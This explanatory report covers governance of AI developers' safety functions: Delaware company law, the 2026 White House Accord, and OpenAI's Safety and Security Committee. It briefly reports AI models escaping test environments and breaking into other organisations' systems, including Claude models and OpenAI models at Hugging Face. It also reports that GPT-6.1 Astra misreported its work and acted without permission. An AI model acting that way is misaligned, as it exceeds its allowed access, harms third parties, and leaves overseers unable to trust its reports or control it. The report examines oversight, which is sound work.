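# Independence of AI developers' safety and disclosure functions from owners and boards

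## What independence means inside a company and who can remove it

The companies that build the most capable AI systems also test those systems for danger and decide when to release them and what to tell the public when something goes wrong. Most of the people who do this work are employees, whom the chief executive can dismiss. The board can dismiss the chief executive, and in some of these companies one owner can dismiss the board. The people who do this work are independent to the extent that they can reach an unwelcome conclusion, act on it or make it known, and keep their jobs and powers.

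A handful of companies in the United States are in this position. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, and Google builds its Gemini models at its Google DeepMind laboratory. They compete with Meta, which owns Facebook, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI business, which is now part of SpaceX. All five train frontier models, meaning general-purpose models that rank among the most capable of their time.

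Anthropic reported four cases in 2026 in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. OpenAI and Meta also disclosed testing incidents (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Much of what outsiders know about such events comes from the companies' own reports, so the people who write them have a good deal of control over what anyone else can know.

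### The work and the people above it

A developer's safety function consists of the people and committees who test models, judge their risk, and advise on or decide release. Staff test a model before and after release to find out, for example, whether it can help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and whether it follows its instructions. Someone then has to weigh the results against the commercial cost of delay and decide whether to release the model. Advising on release is very different from deciding it, and job titles often don't show which of the two a person does.

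The disclosure function consists of the people and procedures that determine what regulators, affected parties and the public learn, and when. Lawyers, security engineers and press officers may all take part. This function can be much more or less independent than the safety function. For example, a company could let its safety team report directly to the board but leave every disclosure decision to a general counsel who works for the chief executive. Oversight, the remaining task, means checking whether the company does the other work properly. A board committee or an outside firm may do this, or no one may be assigned to it.

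All these people answer to the chief executive, who answers to the board. Some companies also have a controlling owner, a person or body with enough votes to choose most of the directors. Others have a parent body, which may be another company or a nonprofit foundation.

### Who can dismiss whom

Company law settles much of this. Delaware's matters most because many large American companies incorporate there, though other states differ in the details. The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* requires a board of directors to manage the company or direct those who do, unless the statute or the company's certificate of incorporation (its founding document, often called the charter) provides otherwise. Shareholders elect the directors, who appoint the chief executive and other senior officers. Many state statutes expressly permit the board to fire an officer with or without cause, according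 to a business law textbook from Lumen Learning. A dismissed officer keeps any rights under an employment contract, but these usually provide money rather than reinstatement.

Directors are harder for their colleagues to remove than officers are. Mondaq's *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation* explains that only shareholders can remove a Delaware director. The state's Court of Chancery restated this rule in *Kurtz v. Holbrook* (2010), when it struck down a proposed bylaw to shrink a board. Shareholders, however, can normally remove directors without giving a reason. The law firm Morris James (2016) describes exceptions for boards with staggered terms, where only some seats come up for election each year, and for companies with cumulative voting, which lets a shareholder cast all their votes for one candidate.

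A committee of directors has only the powers that the board or the charter gives it. Delaware boards may delegate almost all of their authority to committees, as the open casebook H2O notes, but a board can generally revoke by resolution what it delegated by resolution. A safety committee that gets its power to block a model's release from a board resolution therefore keeps that power only as long as a majority of the board agrees. A power written into the charter is harder to remove because amending the charter requires a vote of the shareholders as well as the board, though this adds little protection if one shareholder has most of the votes.

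Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both public benefit corporations. Delaware law requires the directors of such a company to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in the charter. This duty helps a board that wants to hold back a profitable model, because a shareholder who sues over the lost profit will have a weak case. It does far less to make a board hold back a model it wants to release, because the statute doesn't specify how much weight each interest should get, and only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty. Those who sue must together hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. The legal form also does not change who elects the directors.

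The New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq ordinarily require independent directors to hold a majority of a listed company's board seats and to run the committees that set executives' pay and nominate new directors. A controlled company, in which one person or group holds more than half the votes for directors, may skip those requirements but must still have an audit committee of independent directors to oversee its accounts. The exchanges have no equivalent rule for a safety committee.

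Stock exchanges define "independent" more narrowly than the everyday word. An independent director has no job at the company and no material business tie to it. Under the New York exchange's guidance, even a large shareholding does not by itself disqualify a director, because the exchange is concerned with independence from management. A director elected entirely by a founder's votes can therefore qualify as independent.

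### Control with 15% of the shares

A founder can hold most of the votes without owning most of the company. Under the Delaware Code, the charter sets out the powers and rights of each class of stock, so a company can issue one class with one vote per share and another with ten.

Suppose a company has 100 shares. The founder owns 15, with ten votes each, and other investors own 85, with one vote each. The founder therefore has 150 of the 235 votes, or 64%. The founder would win every vote that requires a simple majority, but would bear 15% of any fall in the company's value.

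More generally, if the founder owns a fraction *s* of the shares with *k* votes each, and all other shares carry one vote, the founder's fraction of the votes is *ks* / (*ks* + 1 − *s*). The founder has a majority when *s* exceeds 1/(*k* + 1), which is about 9.1% of the shares if *k* is ten. Ten-vote shares usually convert to one-vote shares when sold, but the founder in the example could sell five of the fifteen and still hold 100 of the 190 votes, or 53%.

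Now suppose that this company's head of safety refuses to approve a model and the founder wants it released. If the founder is also the chief executive, they can get it released in one step, either by dismissing the head of safety or by leaving them in place and giving the decision to someone else. Suppose instead that, as a precaution, the company is run by a hired chief executive and the board has resolved that only its safety committee may dismiss the head of safety. The founder then needs more steps to get the model released.

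1. The founder asks the directors to withdraw the committee's power or to change its members. They can do either by resolution.
2. If the directors refuse, the founder calls a vote to remove them. Removal takes a majority of all the votes that shareholders could cast, which is 118 of 235, and the founder has 150.
3. The founder uses the same 150 votes to elect new directors.
4. The new board rescinds the old resolution. If the chief executive objects, the board appoints another one.
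5. The chief executive dismisses the head of safety and hires a successor.

The other shareholders cannot outvote the founder at any point. Unless the charter forbids it, Delaware also allows shareholders to act by written consent without a meeting, so the second and third steps can be quick.

The founder's obstacles are mostly delay and embarrassment. If a third of the board comes up for election each year and shareholders need cause to remove anyone sooner, the founder must wait for two annual elections to win a majority. Under cumulative voting, the outside investors' 85 votes would secure three seats on a board of nine. Those three directors could ask awkward questions and inspect records, but the other six could outvote them. Directors also have a legal duty to oversee serious safety risks, which may make some of them hesitate, and the head of safety may talk to the press. In a company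 that depends on public trust, these obstacles could be enough to change a founder's mind, but the decision is still the founder's.

This would rarely come to a vote, because a director who can predict how the second step would end has a reason to give way at the first.

A parent company that owns all of a subsidiary's shares can remove a function's independence more directly, because it alone elects the subsidiary's entire board. If the parent is a nonprofit with no shareholders, much depends on how the nonprofit's board chooses its members.

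### Independent of whom

A checker can be independent of a company's management without being independent of its board or owner. A head of safety who reports to a board committee that also sets their pay has some protection from the chief executive but none from the board. Independence from the board requires a power that the directors cannot revoke on their own, such as one that the charter gives to a separate body. A checker is independent of the owner only if the owner cannot replace the people who protect the checker. Nobody in the worked example is independent of the owner, including any directors who meet the stock exchange's definition of independence.

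Independence from the company means that the checker's job and income come from somewhere else. An outside auditor has a different employer, but if the company chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor has a reason to want the contract renewed. However, an evaluator with no tie to the company may see less of a model than a junior engineer does, because the company has no obligation to give the evaluator access.

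Six questions bring out these differences, and they apply as well to older professions, such as internal audit, as to AI companies.

1. **Appointment and removal.** Who chooses the checker, who can dismiss the checker, and does a dismissal require a reason?
2. **Pay and budget.** Who sets the salary or fee, and who controls the staff and computing power that the tests need? An executive can leave a head of safety in post and starve the team.
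3. **Reporting line.** Who receives the findings first, and can anyone soften them on their way to the board?
4. **Access.** Which models, records and staff can the checker see, and who can refuse? Models that a company uses internally and has not released are the hard case.
5. **Power to stop.** Can the checker halt a release or a training run, or only advise against it, and who can overrule the checker?
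6. **Power to publish.** Can the checker inform regulators, victims or the public without the company's permission?

The protections that make a reviewer independent depend on one another. A veto over releases does little if the executive it constrains can immediately replace the person who holds it, and a guaranteed term of office does not help a reviewer who never learns that a model exists.

### The White House Accord

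On 29 September 2026 six companies endorsed a common design for this kind of checking by signing the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Donald Trump. Trump had told federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". He had invited nearly two dozen technology executives to lunch at the White House. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended but did not sign, the Hindustan Times reported.

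*White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (The Western Journal, 2026) quotes the signers' description of four layers of controls and audits. The first layer is internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and behavior in training and in use, especially for cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and unauthorized access to systems. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems the team finds. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" makes the same assessment from outside. Finally, an independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company remedies any problems.

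The accord has no legal force, though Trump told reporters that it was "morally binding" (Eastland, 2026, *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*). It creates no penalties and puts no agency in charge of compliance (National Law Review, *Trump’s AI Accord*), though the signers allowed that it might later make sense to turn the steps into law. Amodei called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

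In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former negotiator for CFIUS, the government committee that reviews foreign investments, examines the pact's verbs. The signers "believe each company should implement" the four layers, but they use "will" only to promise to meet regularly. That reading is slightly harsh, because the signers also wrote that "each of our companies are committed to doing this".

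The sentence could matter because the most likely means of enforcement would rest on it. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices, and a company that breaks a public commitment may be deceiving its customers. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, made this argument in WBOI's *Takeaways from Trump's summit with AI leaders* (2026). Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* listed the same possibility as one of the accord's strengths. But it is hard to prove that a company broke a vague promise, and Cato also asked who would determine whether a company's controls were "robust". Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor quoted in Nautilus's *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*, objected that the companies could define safety on their own terms. Wheeler (2026)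 made much the same argument about the scope of their oversight in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*.

The accord properly answers only one of the six questions, the one about reporting lines, by sending findings to the board committee. The signers did not settle who picks the auditor, who pays, what the auditor may see, or whether anyone may publish the results. The committee is supposed to ensure that the company fixes problems, but the text gives it no explicit power to hold back a model.

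The signers also didn't define "independent" for either the auditor or the committee. If the word has its stock exchange meaning, the founder with 64% of the votes could elect every committee member and replace them all a year later.

The gap over auditors drew more comment. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) noted that a firm could issue a favourable report and satisfy the accord even if it had helped to design the safety controls it was judging, or had agreed to a scope so narrow that it excluded the main risks. Desai wants auditors to disclose their commercial relationships, work to defined criteria and undergo outside quality reviews. Desai's company sells accredited audits of this kind and would gain from such rules, but the point about conflicts of interest still holds. Cato, by contrast, welcomed the fact that developers can choose their own auditor without a government licence, seeing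 it as a way to avoid the usual failings of state licensing. The disagreement comes down to whether an auditor's concern for its reputation can outweigh its interest in keeping the client.

Evaluators' ideological ties are in dispute as well as their financial ones. Eastland reported that administration officials had long distrusted the groups best suited to evaluate frontier models because many have links to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often favour slower AI development. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, had called outside assessments "pseudoscience". If a safety researcher rejects an auditor as too close to the company, an official might still reject the researcher's preferred alternative because of its links to effective altruism.

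On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force and accepted some dates, listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company is to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. Each also "will aim to" have its independent board committee meet by 31 January to review compliance. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

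The order of the dates also matters for independence, because a company can hire its auditor a month before its board committee has to meet, which leaves management free to choose. By contrast, US law on financial audits requires a listed company's board audit committee to appoint the outside auditor, set the fee and oversee the work.

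## OpenAI: the nonprofit board and its Safety and Security Committee

When OpenAI signed the accord, it already had a Safety and Security Committee on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. The committee has the formal power to stop the release of a model, a power the accord does not include. The same board once used the strongest power a board has over management when it dismissed the chief executive, but it had to reinstate him within five days.

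### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. To raise money, it later added a for-profit arm that the nonprofit's board controlled. In November 2023 three of the board's six members worked for OpenAI: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president and chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher. On 17 November Sutskever and the outsiders dismissed Altman at a meeting held without Brockman.

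Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, recount what followed. The board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples. Brockman lost the chair and resigned as president the same day. By 18 November investors and employees were pressing the directors to take both men back, but on the 19th the directors appointed a new interim chief executive, Emmett Shear. The next day Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, announced that Altman and Brockman would run a new AI laboratory there. Nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees then signed a letter threatening to join them unless the directors reinstated the pair and resigned. Altman returned on 22 November, and of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo kept a seat.

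The directors lost, without being outvoted, because Microsoft had assured the staff that there were jobs for all of them. The employees would have lost little by resigning together, and the board would have been left in charge of an almost empty company.

Money may also have mattered. Employees owned equity in the for-profit arm, and the dismissal put at risk an upcoming sale of their shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The people who signed the letter didn't mention this, writing instead that the directors lacked the competence to oversee OpenAI and had undermined its mission. Many of them probably meant it, but the sums can be large even for people who came to work on safety. Lopatto and Field (2026), reporting from a trial over the company's history, wrote that Josh Achiam, who joined in 2017 as a safety researcher, has sold more than $10 million of OpenAI shares and holds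 millions of dollars more.

The directors made their position worse by explaining so little. Staff heard a general accusation of dishonesty but no example of it, so they had nothing to weigh against the prospect of losing their employer and perhaps a large payout.

The reasons came out later. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* summarised reports that Altman had misled the board, in one case by making a director believe that McCauley wanted Toner removed. Sutskever had reportedly compiled 20 examples of Altman misleading executives. In the 2026 trial, former directors also said they had raised concerns about OpenAI's safety processes, according to Courthouse News.

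OpenAI's account relies on a review that the new board commissioned from the law firm WilmerHale. In its March 2024 summary, the company accepted that the old board had acted within its discretion but reported that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Altman rejoined the board. Toner and McCauley responded that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable". Transformer cites a Washington Post report that employees had no confidential way to give the investigators information, which makes the review harder to rely on.

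Both sides agree that trust had broken down, but they differ over whether that is a safety matter. The former directors have the better argument because, whatever started the dispute, a board can't oversee safety if it can't rely on what the chief executive tells it.

### A committee with Altman on it, then without him

In May 2024 Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned. OpenAI closed the team, which had worked on how to control AI systems more capable than people. The same month it announced the Safety and Security Committee, which would make recommendations to the full board on critical safety decisions.

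Altman and other directors were among the committee's first members. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* lists five employees who joined them, including the chief scientist, the head of security and the head of the team that tested for catastrophic risks. The committee therefore included several of the people whose work it was supposed to examine, as well as Altman, the executive who stood to lose most from a delay.

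OpenAI reorganized its Safety and Security Committee in September 2024. Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony, all OpenAI directors. Sam Altman and the other OpenAI employees left the committee, and a spokesperson declined to comment on Altman's departure. By February 2025, OpenAI was describing the committee as overseeing major model releases (OpenAI, 2025).

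At this stage the committee's powers rested on a resolution that the nonprofit's board had passed on 15 September 2024 and could revoke. The committee became harder to abolish because OpenAI wanted to restructure.

OpenAI wanted to become a more conventional business that could raise capital easily, and its first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight. State attorneys general supervise charities on the public's behalf, so OpenAI needed California and Delaware not to object. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024 and worked with Rob Bonta, her counterpart in California. OpenAI changed the plan, and the two states accepted the new version in October 2025. The business became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, and the nonprofit Foundation stayed in control of it.

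KPBS (2025) reported that the Foundation received about 26% of the company, a stake then worth $130 billion. Microsoft, employees and other investors hold the rest. A special class of shares, Class N, gives the Foundation alone the power to appoint the company's directors. These shares give a charity control beyond its stake, much as ten-vote shares do for a founder.

### What the attorneys general obtained

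The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the terms, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) summarizes them. The committee may oversee and review how OpenAI handles safety and security when it develops and deploys models. It may require the company to reduce a risk or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The memorandum also required the Foundation and the company to sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

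When committee members or company directors decide a safety or security issue, they must consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not weigh shareholders' financial interests. This is much stricter than the usual duty of a public benefit corporation's directors, who must balance those interests with the public benefit.

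OpenAI has not explained publicly what it counts as a "safety and security" issue, as Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed the restructuring, points out in a review of how well the company has kept its promises. A narrow definition would limit both the committee's approval right and the ban on considering profit. It is also unclear how far the committee's powers cover models that OpenAI trains or uses internally. Under the memorandum, the committee can require safeguards up to and including halting a release, but its approval right extends to "development" and may therefore cover a training run.

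#### Who sits on the committee, and on which board

The Safety and Security Committee had four members when O'Brien (2025) interviewed Kolter for *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*. Kolter sat only on the nonprofit's board, while the other three also sat on the company's.

The full boards overlapped just as much. By Not For Private Gain's count, the nonprofit Foundation had ten directors in early September 2026, and all but Kolter were also directors of the company. If the company's leaders objected to a decision by the committee, they could appeal to the Foundation's board, which can change the committee's membership and powers. The board has to give California's attorney general advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, but it doesn't need consent. The contract is no harder to change, because the two parties to it have nearly the same directors and only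 have to send the attorney general a copy of any material amendment.

The nonprofit has no shareholders, and its directors choose their own successors. This protects the directors from investors, who cannot vote them out, but it also means that nobody outside the board can replace them if they grow too close to the company.

Business ties further weaken the board's independence. Not For Private Gain lists six of the ten directors as having commercial links to OpenAI or its market. For example, D'Angelo's Quora is a large customer, as are the banks run by David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined the nonprofit and company boards in July 2026. The memorandum requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent, but the company's board decides who qualifies.

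The overlap has some advantages. A director who attends the company's meetings knows about a planned release long before it reaches the committee, and can raise the committee's concerns when the company sets its budget. The memorandum requires directors who sit on both boards to take yearly training in their separate duties, though one of the trainers is the company's chief compliance officer.

Kolter gets much of this knowledge without the divided loyalty. He may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees as a non-voting observer, and he receives the directors' regular materials plus anything else they get on safety and security. But this access covers only what management tells the directors, so it doesn't help with a problem that management has missed or kept to itself.

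#### What the states can enforce

California can take a dispute over the memorandum to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the attorney general's written consent. The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change in the company's mission or a material reduction in the rights of its Class N shares. The attorney general may hire experts to study such a proposal at the Foundation's expense. Senior company staff must be available to the attorney general's office every quarter. Delaware receives advance notice of significant changes in governance, and its attorney general represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, in this case all of humanity.

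Most of these are rights to receive information and to sue. The memorandum sets no penalties and gives neither state a say over any particular model. A court could presumably order the company to obey a committee decision it had ignored, but would have much more trouble intervening if the committee saw a danger and made no decision. Both offices also have other powers over charities. MLex reported that, before the agreements, they had written to OpenAI's board that safe deployment "will be required and enforced by our respective offices".

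OpenAI reportedly plans to list its shares in 2027 or sooner, which will test this arrangement. The Foundation keeps its power to appoint directors only while it holds the Class N shares, and its board can give up those shares after the 21 days' notice. The memorandum also describes the power to appoint directors as "sole" but not the power to remove them, so other shareholders may share the removal power.

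Some critics think the legal details matter little. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The attempt to remove Altman is arguably a counterexample, although it failed. Evidence about the Safety and Security Committee emerged only later, in court.

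### The people and groups beneath it

The committee's members are part-time directors, so they depend on what OpenAI's employees find and choose to pass on. Kolter told the court in May 2026 that about 200 people work on safety at the company. Lopatto and Field list several teams. The safety systems team builds guardrails and runs evaluations, preparedness handles the most severe risks, alignment trains models to act in line with human values, and model policy writes the specification for how models should behave. Others carry out investigations.

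The Safety Advisory Group, a body of senior employees from different parts of the company, sits above these teams. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, the group recommends what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board committee oversees the decision. Leadership could therefore release a model against the group's advice if the committee did not step in.

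The group is entirely internal. Obsolete reported in April 2025 that its chair was Sandhini Agarwal, who had worked at OpenAI for five years, and that the leadership rotates in one-year terms. A spokesperson said the rotation balanced continuity with fresh perspectives. A fixed term can protect a chair from dismissal during a dispute, but only if nobody can cut it short. A chair who serves for a year also soon needs another job from the executives whose models they have been judging.

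Management can freely reassign the people who supply the committee's evidence, as the history of the head of preparedness post shows. OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry out of the post in July 2024 without a public announcement. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left it the following spring to work on healthcare applications, and OpenAI spread the work across several teams. In February 2026 Altman announced that Dylan Scandinaro, from Anthropic, would fill the post, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*. Candela described his own move as a choice, and all of these changes may have had legitimate reasons. But the agreements with the states give the committee no explicit role in hiring or removing the people it relies on for evidence.

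#### Safety cases

OpenAI has recently begun to change the safety documentation it requires. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, the company wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by earning rewards. The early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

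A safety case shifts the burden of proof to the developers, who have to state why they think nothing will go wrong. A part-time director can then look for the weakest step in their argument, rather than work out the risks from a list of test results. In the nuclear industry, a regulator with its own engineers reads the case, whereas at OpenAI the first readers are the developers' colleagues. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a November post, a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and again before public release. The company added that its determinations "may be" reviewed with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board committee, which leaves it unclear which decisions reach either body.

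The advisory group also has little legal protection. In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with a California statute and the European Union's code of practice, and said it would keep using the Preparedness Framework as its own approach to the most serious risks. Under the California statute, a developer that breaks its published framework faces penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Not For Private Gain found that the new document omits the advisory group's responsibility for judging whether a model has crossed a risk threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient. That responsibility appears only in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI can revise at any time. As of September 2026, OpenAI had not revised the Preparedness Framework to mention the committee's power to halt a release.

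### Safety under a research executive

In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety department under a research executive. The head of safety systems announced that he was leaving the same month. The company had made a similar choice in 2024, when it closed the Superalignment team and described the change as "integrating the group more deeply across its research efforts".

The case for integrating safety with research is practical. Many of a model's faults arise in training, where researchers decide what to reward. A separate team that receives the finished model can do little except recommend a delay, but people who work alongside the researchers can change the training before a fault takes hold. Safety work also needs resources that the research department controls. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* put the extra computing load of the company's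 new monitoring at 20% during development. An executive who runs both departments can allocate that computing power without negotiating for it.

The case against this arrangement is that the executive who oversees the testers also has to produce better models on time. A bad test result is bad news for the person who sets the testers' pay and headcount, and who may be the first to hear it. Testing can suffer even if nobody suppresses a result, because the team may learn which findings are unwelcome or find that the tests it wants to run are never funded.

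Leike's experience supports arguments both for and against separating safety teams from research and product teams. When he resigned in 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had been "struggling for compute", although OpenAI had promised it 20% of its computing power. This suggests that research and products take priority when they compete with safety for the same computing power. But Leike's team lost out even though it was separate and had a public promise behind it, so organisational separation doesn't achieve much if somebody else controls the budget.

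Both arguments can be right because they concern different jobs. The engineers who build safeguards probably belong with the researchers, but the people who decide whether the safeguards are good enough would risk losing much more independence under that arrangement. OpenAI could put the engineers under research and have the reviewers report to the committee, with a budget that the research executive cannot change. At present, the Safety Advisory Group, which advises the company's leadership, is mainly responsible for judging the safeguards.

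### The committee's record

For its first two years, outsiders could not tell whether the committee had ever used its powers. In November 2025, O'Brien asked Kolter whether the committee had halted a release or required changes to one. Kolter declined to answer, saying its proceedings were confidential.

In May 2026, Kolter testified under oath in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, who accused Altman and the company of abandoning its charitable purpose. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that the jury sided with Altman. Kolter testified that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models", and that its requests for more information before a final review had caused delays many other times. He said the committee had met no pushback.

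Kolter's account is evidence that the committee does something, and even Not For Private Gain, a critic of OpenAI, called it encouraging and rated the company compliant on this point. But it does not show that the committee has overruled management. Kolter described requests that management accepted, and he did not say which models they concerned, how long the delays lasted or whether the company's own staff had also wanted more time. There is no publicly known case in which the committee stopped a release that executives insisted on.

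A veto can work without open conflict. Executives who expect a refusal may fix the model first, and staff and investors can accept the delay of one model far more easily than the removal of their chief executive. But there would also be no pushback if the committee asked only for delays that management was happy to grant. Distinguishing these cases would require the dates of the delays and the reasons for them, which OpenAI has not published. The memorandum requires the company to report publicly on its mission at least once a year, and Not For Private Gain asked it to disclose when the committee had acted in the first report, due around October 2026.

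The committee's resources are another weak point. In 2025 Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode, told O'Brien that he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire staff. A year later Calvin signed Not For Private Gain's review, which found no public sign that the Foundation had anyone dedicated to overseeing the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the trial that the company "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization".

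The wording of the agreements doesn't quite support the review's suggestion that this may breach them. The company must provide whatever staff and technology the Foundation reasonably requires, free of charge, and the Foundation's board makes the final decision if they disagree. If the committee has no staff of its own, that is probably because the Foundation's board has not asked for any, which is a worse sign for the committee's independence than a refusal by the company would be. Staffing also matters in practice. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about earlier containment failures before OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

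#### Who held back GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its GPT-6.1 Astra model because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch it in October.

The model was better than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, at finishing long tasks without help but did worse on tests of alignment (how well a model does what people want), according to Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. It was less honest with users about what it had and had not done, went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that might have been unsafe. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model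 within its limits and stopping it from lazily giving up when it meets an obstacle.

As far as the public record shows, management made this decision. Jain explained it to the press. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) attributes it to OpenAI, and neither that article nor the other press accounts mention the committee. In its November post, the company cited the model as an example of how "we" hold back releases. The committee may have reviewed or prompted the decision, but nobody at OpenAI has said so.

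The episode still counts in favour of OpenAI's internal safety work. The company scrapped the release of a more capable model on the eve of its annual developers' conference, after its own staff had found the faults. The loss was moderate, however. OpenAI had unveiled GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and added two more models the week before, and a spokesperson said others would follow soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. Altman had also just endorsed a call for slower development. A committee's veto matters most when the model is the company's only answer to a rival and the executives want to release it, and this was not such a case.

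#### Paul Christiano's appointment

Earlier in September, Paul Christiano had joined the Foundation's board and the committee. He is an alignment researcher who worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later led AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the chance of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three.

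Christiano also wrote that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". He became the committee's second member with deep technical knowledge of AI. He had put his disagreement on record before he started, and a later resignation in protest would attract attention.

Raj reports in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* that Christiano attends the company's board as a non-voting observer. He therefore became the second nonprofit director without a seat on that board. Delaware had required two such directors within a year of the restructuring, and OpenAI met that condition about seven weeks before the deadline. California's slightly different wording requires "at least one current NFP director", besides the committee's chair,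 to serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" means someone who was a director when the parties signed in October 2025, Christiano does not count, and one of the directors from that time would have to leave the company's board. The word may only mean a sitting director, which is surely how OpenAI reads it.

The appointment changed the balance of votes less, and it gave the committee no new powers. If the other members all stayed, dual directors still hold three of the committee's five seats and nine of the eleven on the Foundation's board. Christiano's standard of external verification is also hard to apply to a committee that keeps its proceedings confidential. He can argue for publishing more, but the memorandum gives neither him nor the committee an explicit right to publish without the company's agreement.

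### A committee required by law

OpenAI has its committee because it chose to create one and two attorneys general had the leverage to preserve it. Fan and Nguyen, both law professors, propose that states amend their corporate law to require every AI startup to have an AI safety committee of three independent directors, all experts in the field. The committee would keep up with the risks, recommend a compliance framework to the full board, require periodic audits and set up a structure for holding management to account. It is modeled on the audit, pay and nominating committees that listed companies already have. Fan and Nguyen concede that this would cost young companies money but consider the danger serious enough to justify it.

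They wrote before the 2025 agreements and relied mainly on the series of resignations from OpenAI's safety teams in 2024, which they took as a sign that its combination of nonprofit and business did not work. The proposal is attractive because a board could not abolish the committee by resolution, and companies not controlled by a charity would need one too. Kolter's testimony gives the proposal some support, since it suggests that a few directors with a formal role can slow a release without destroying the company.

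The committee Fan and Nguyen propose would be weaker than OpenAI's in one respect, because it would make recommendations to the full board and they do not give it the power to halt a model. They also want the board to prioritize safety "for the benefit of the shareholders", whereas OpenAI's directors must not consider shareholders' financial interests in safety decisions. The proposed committee's members would have no more protection from a controlling owner than other independent directors have.

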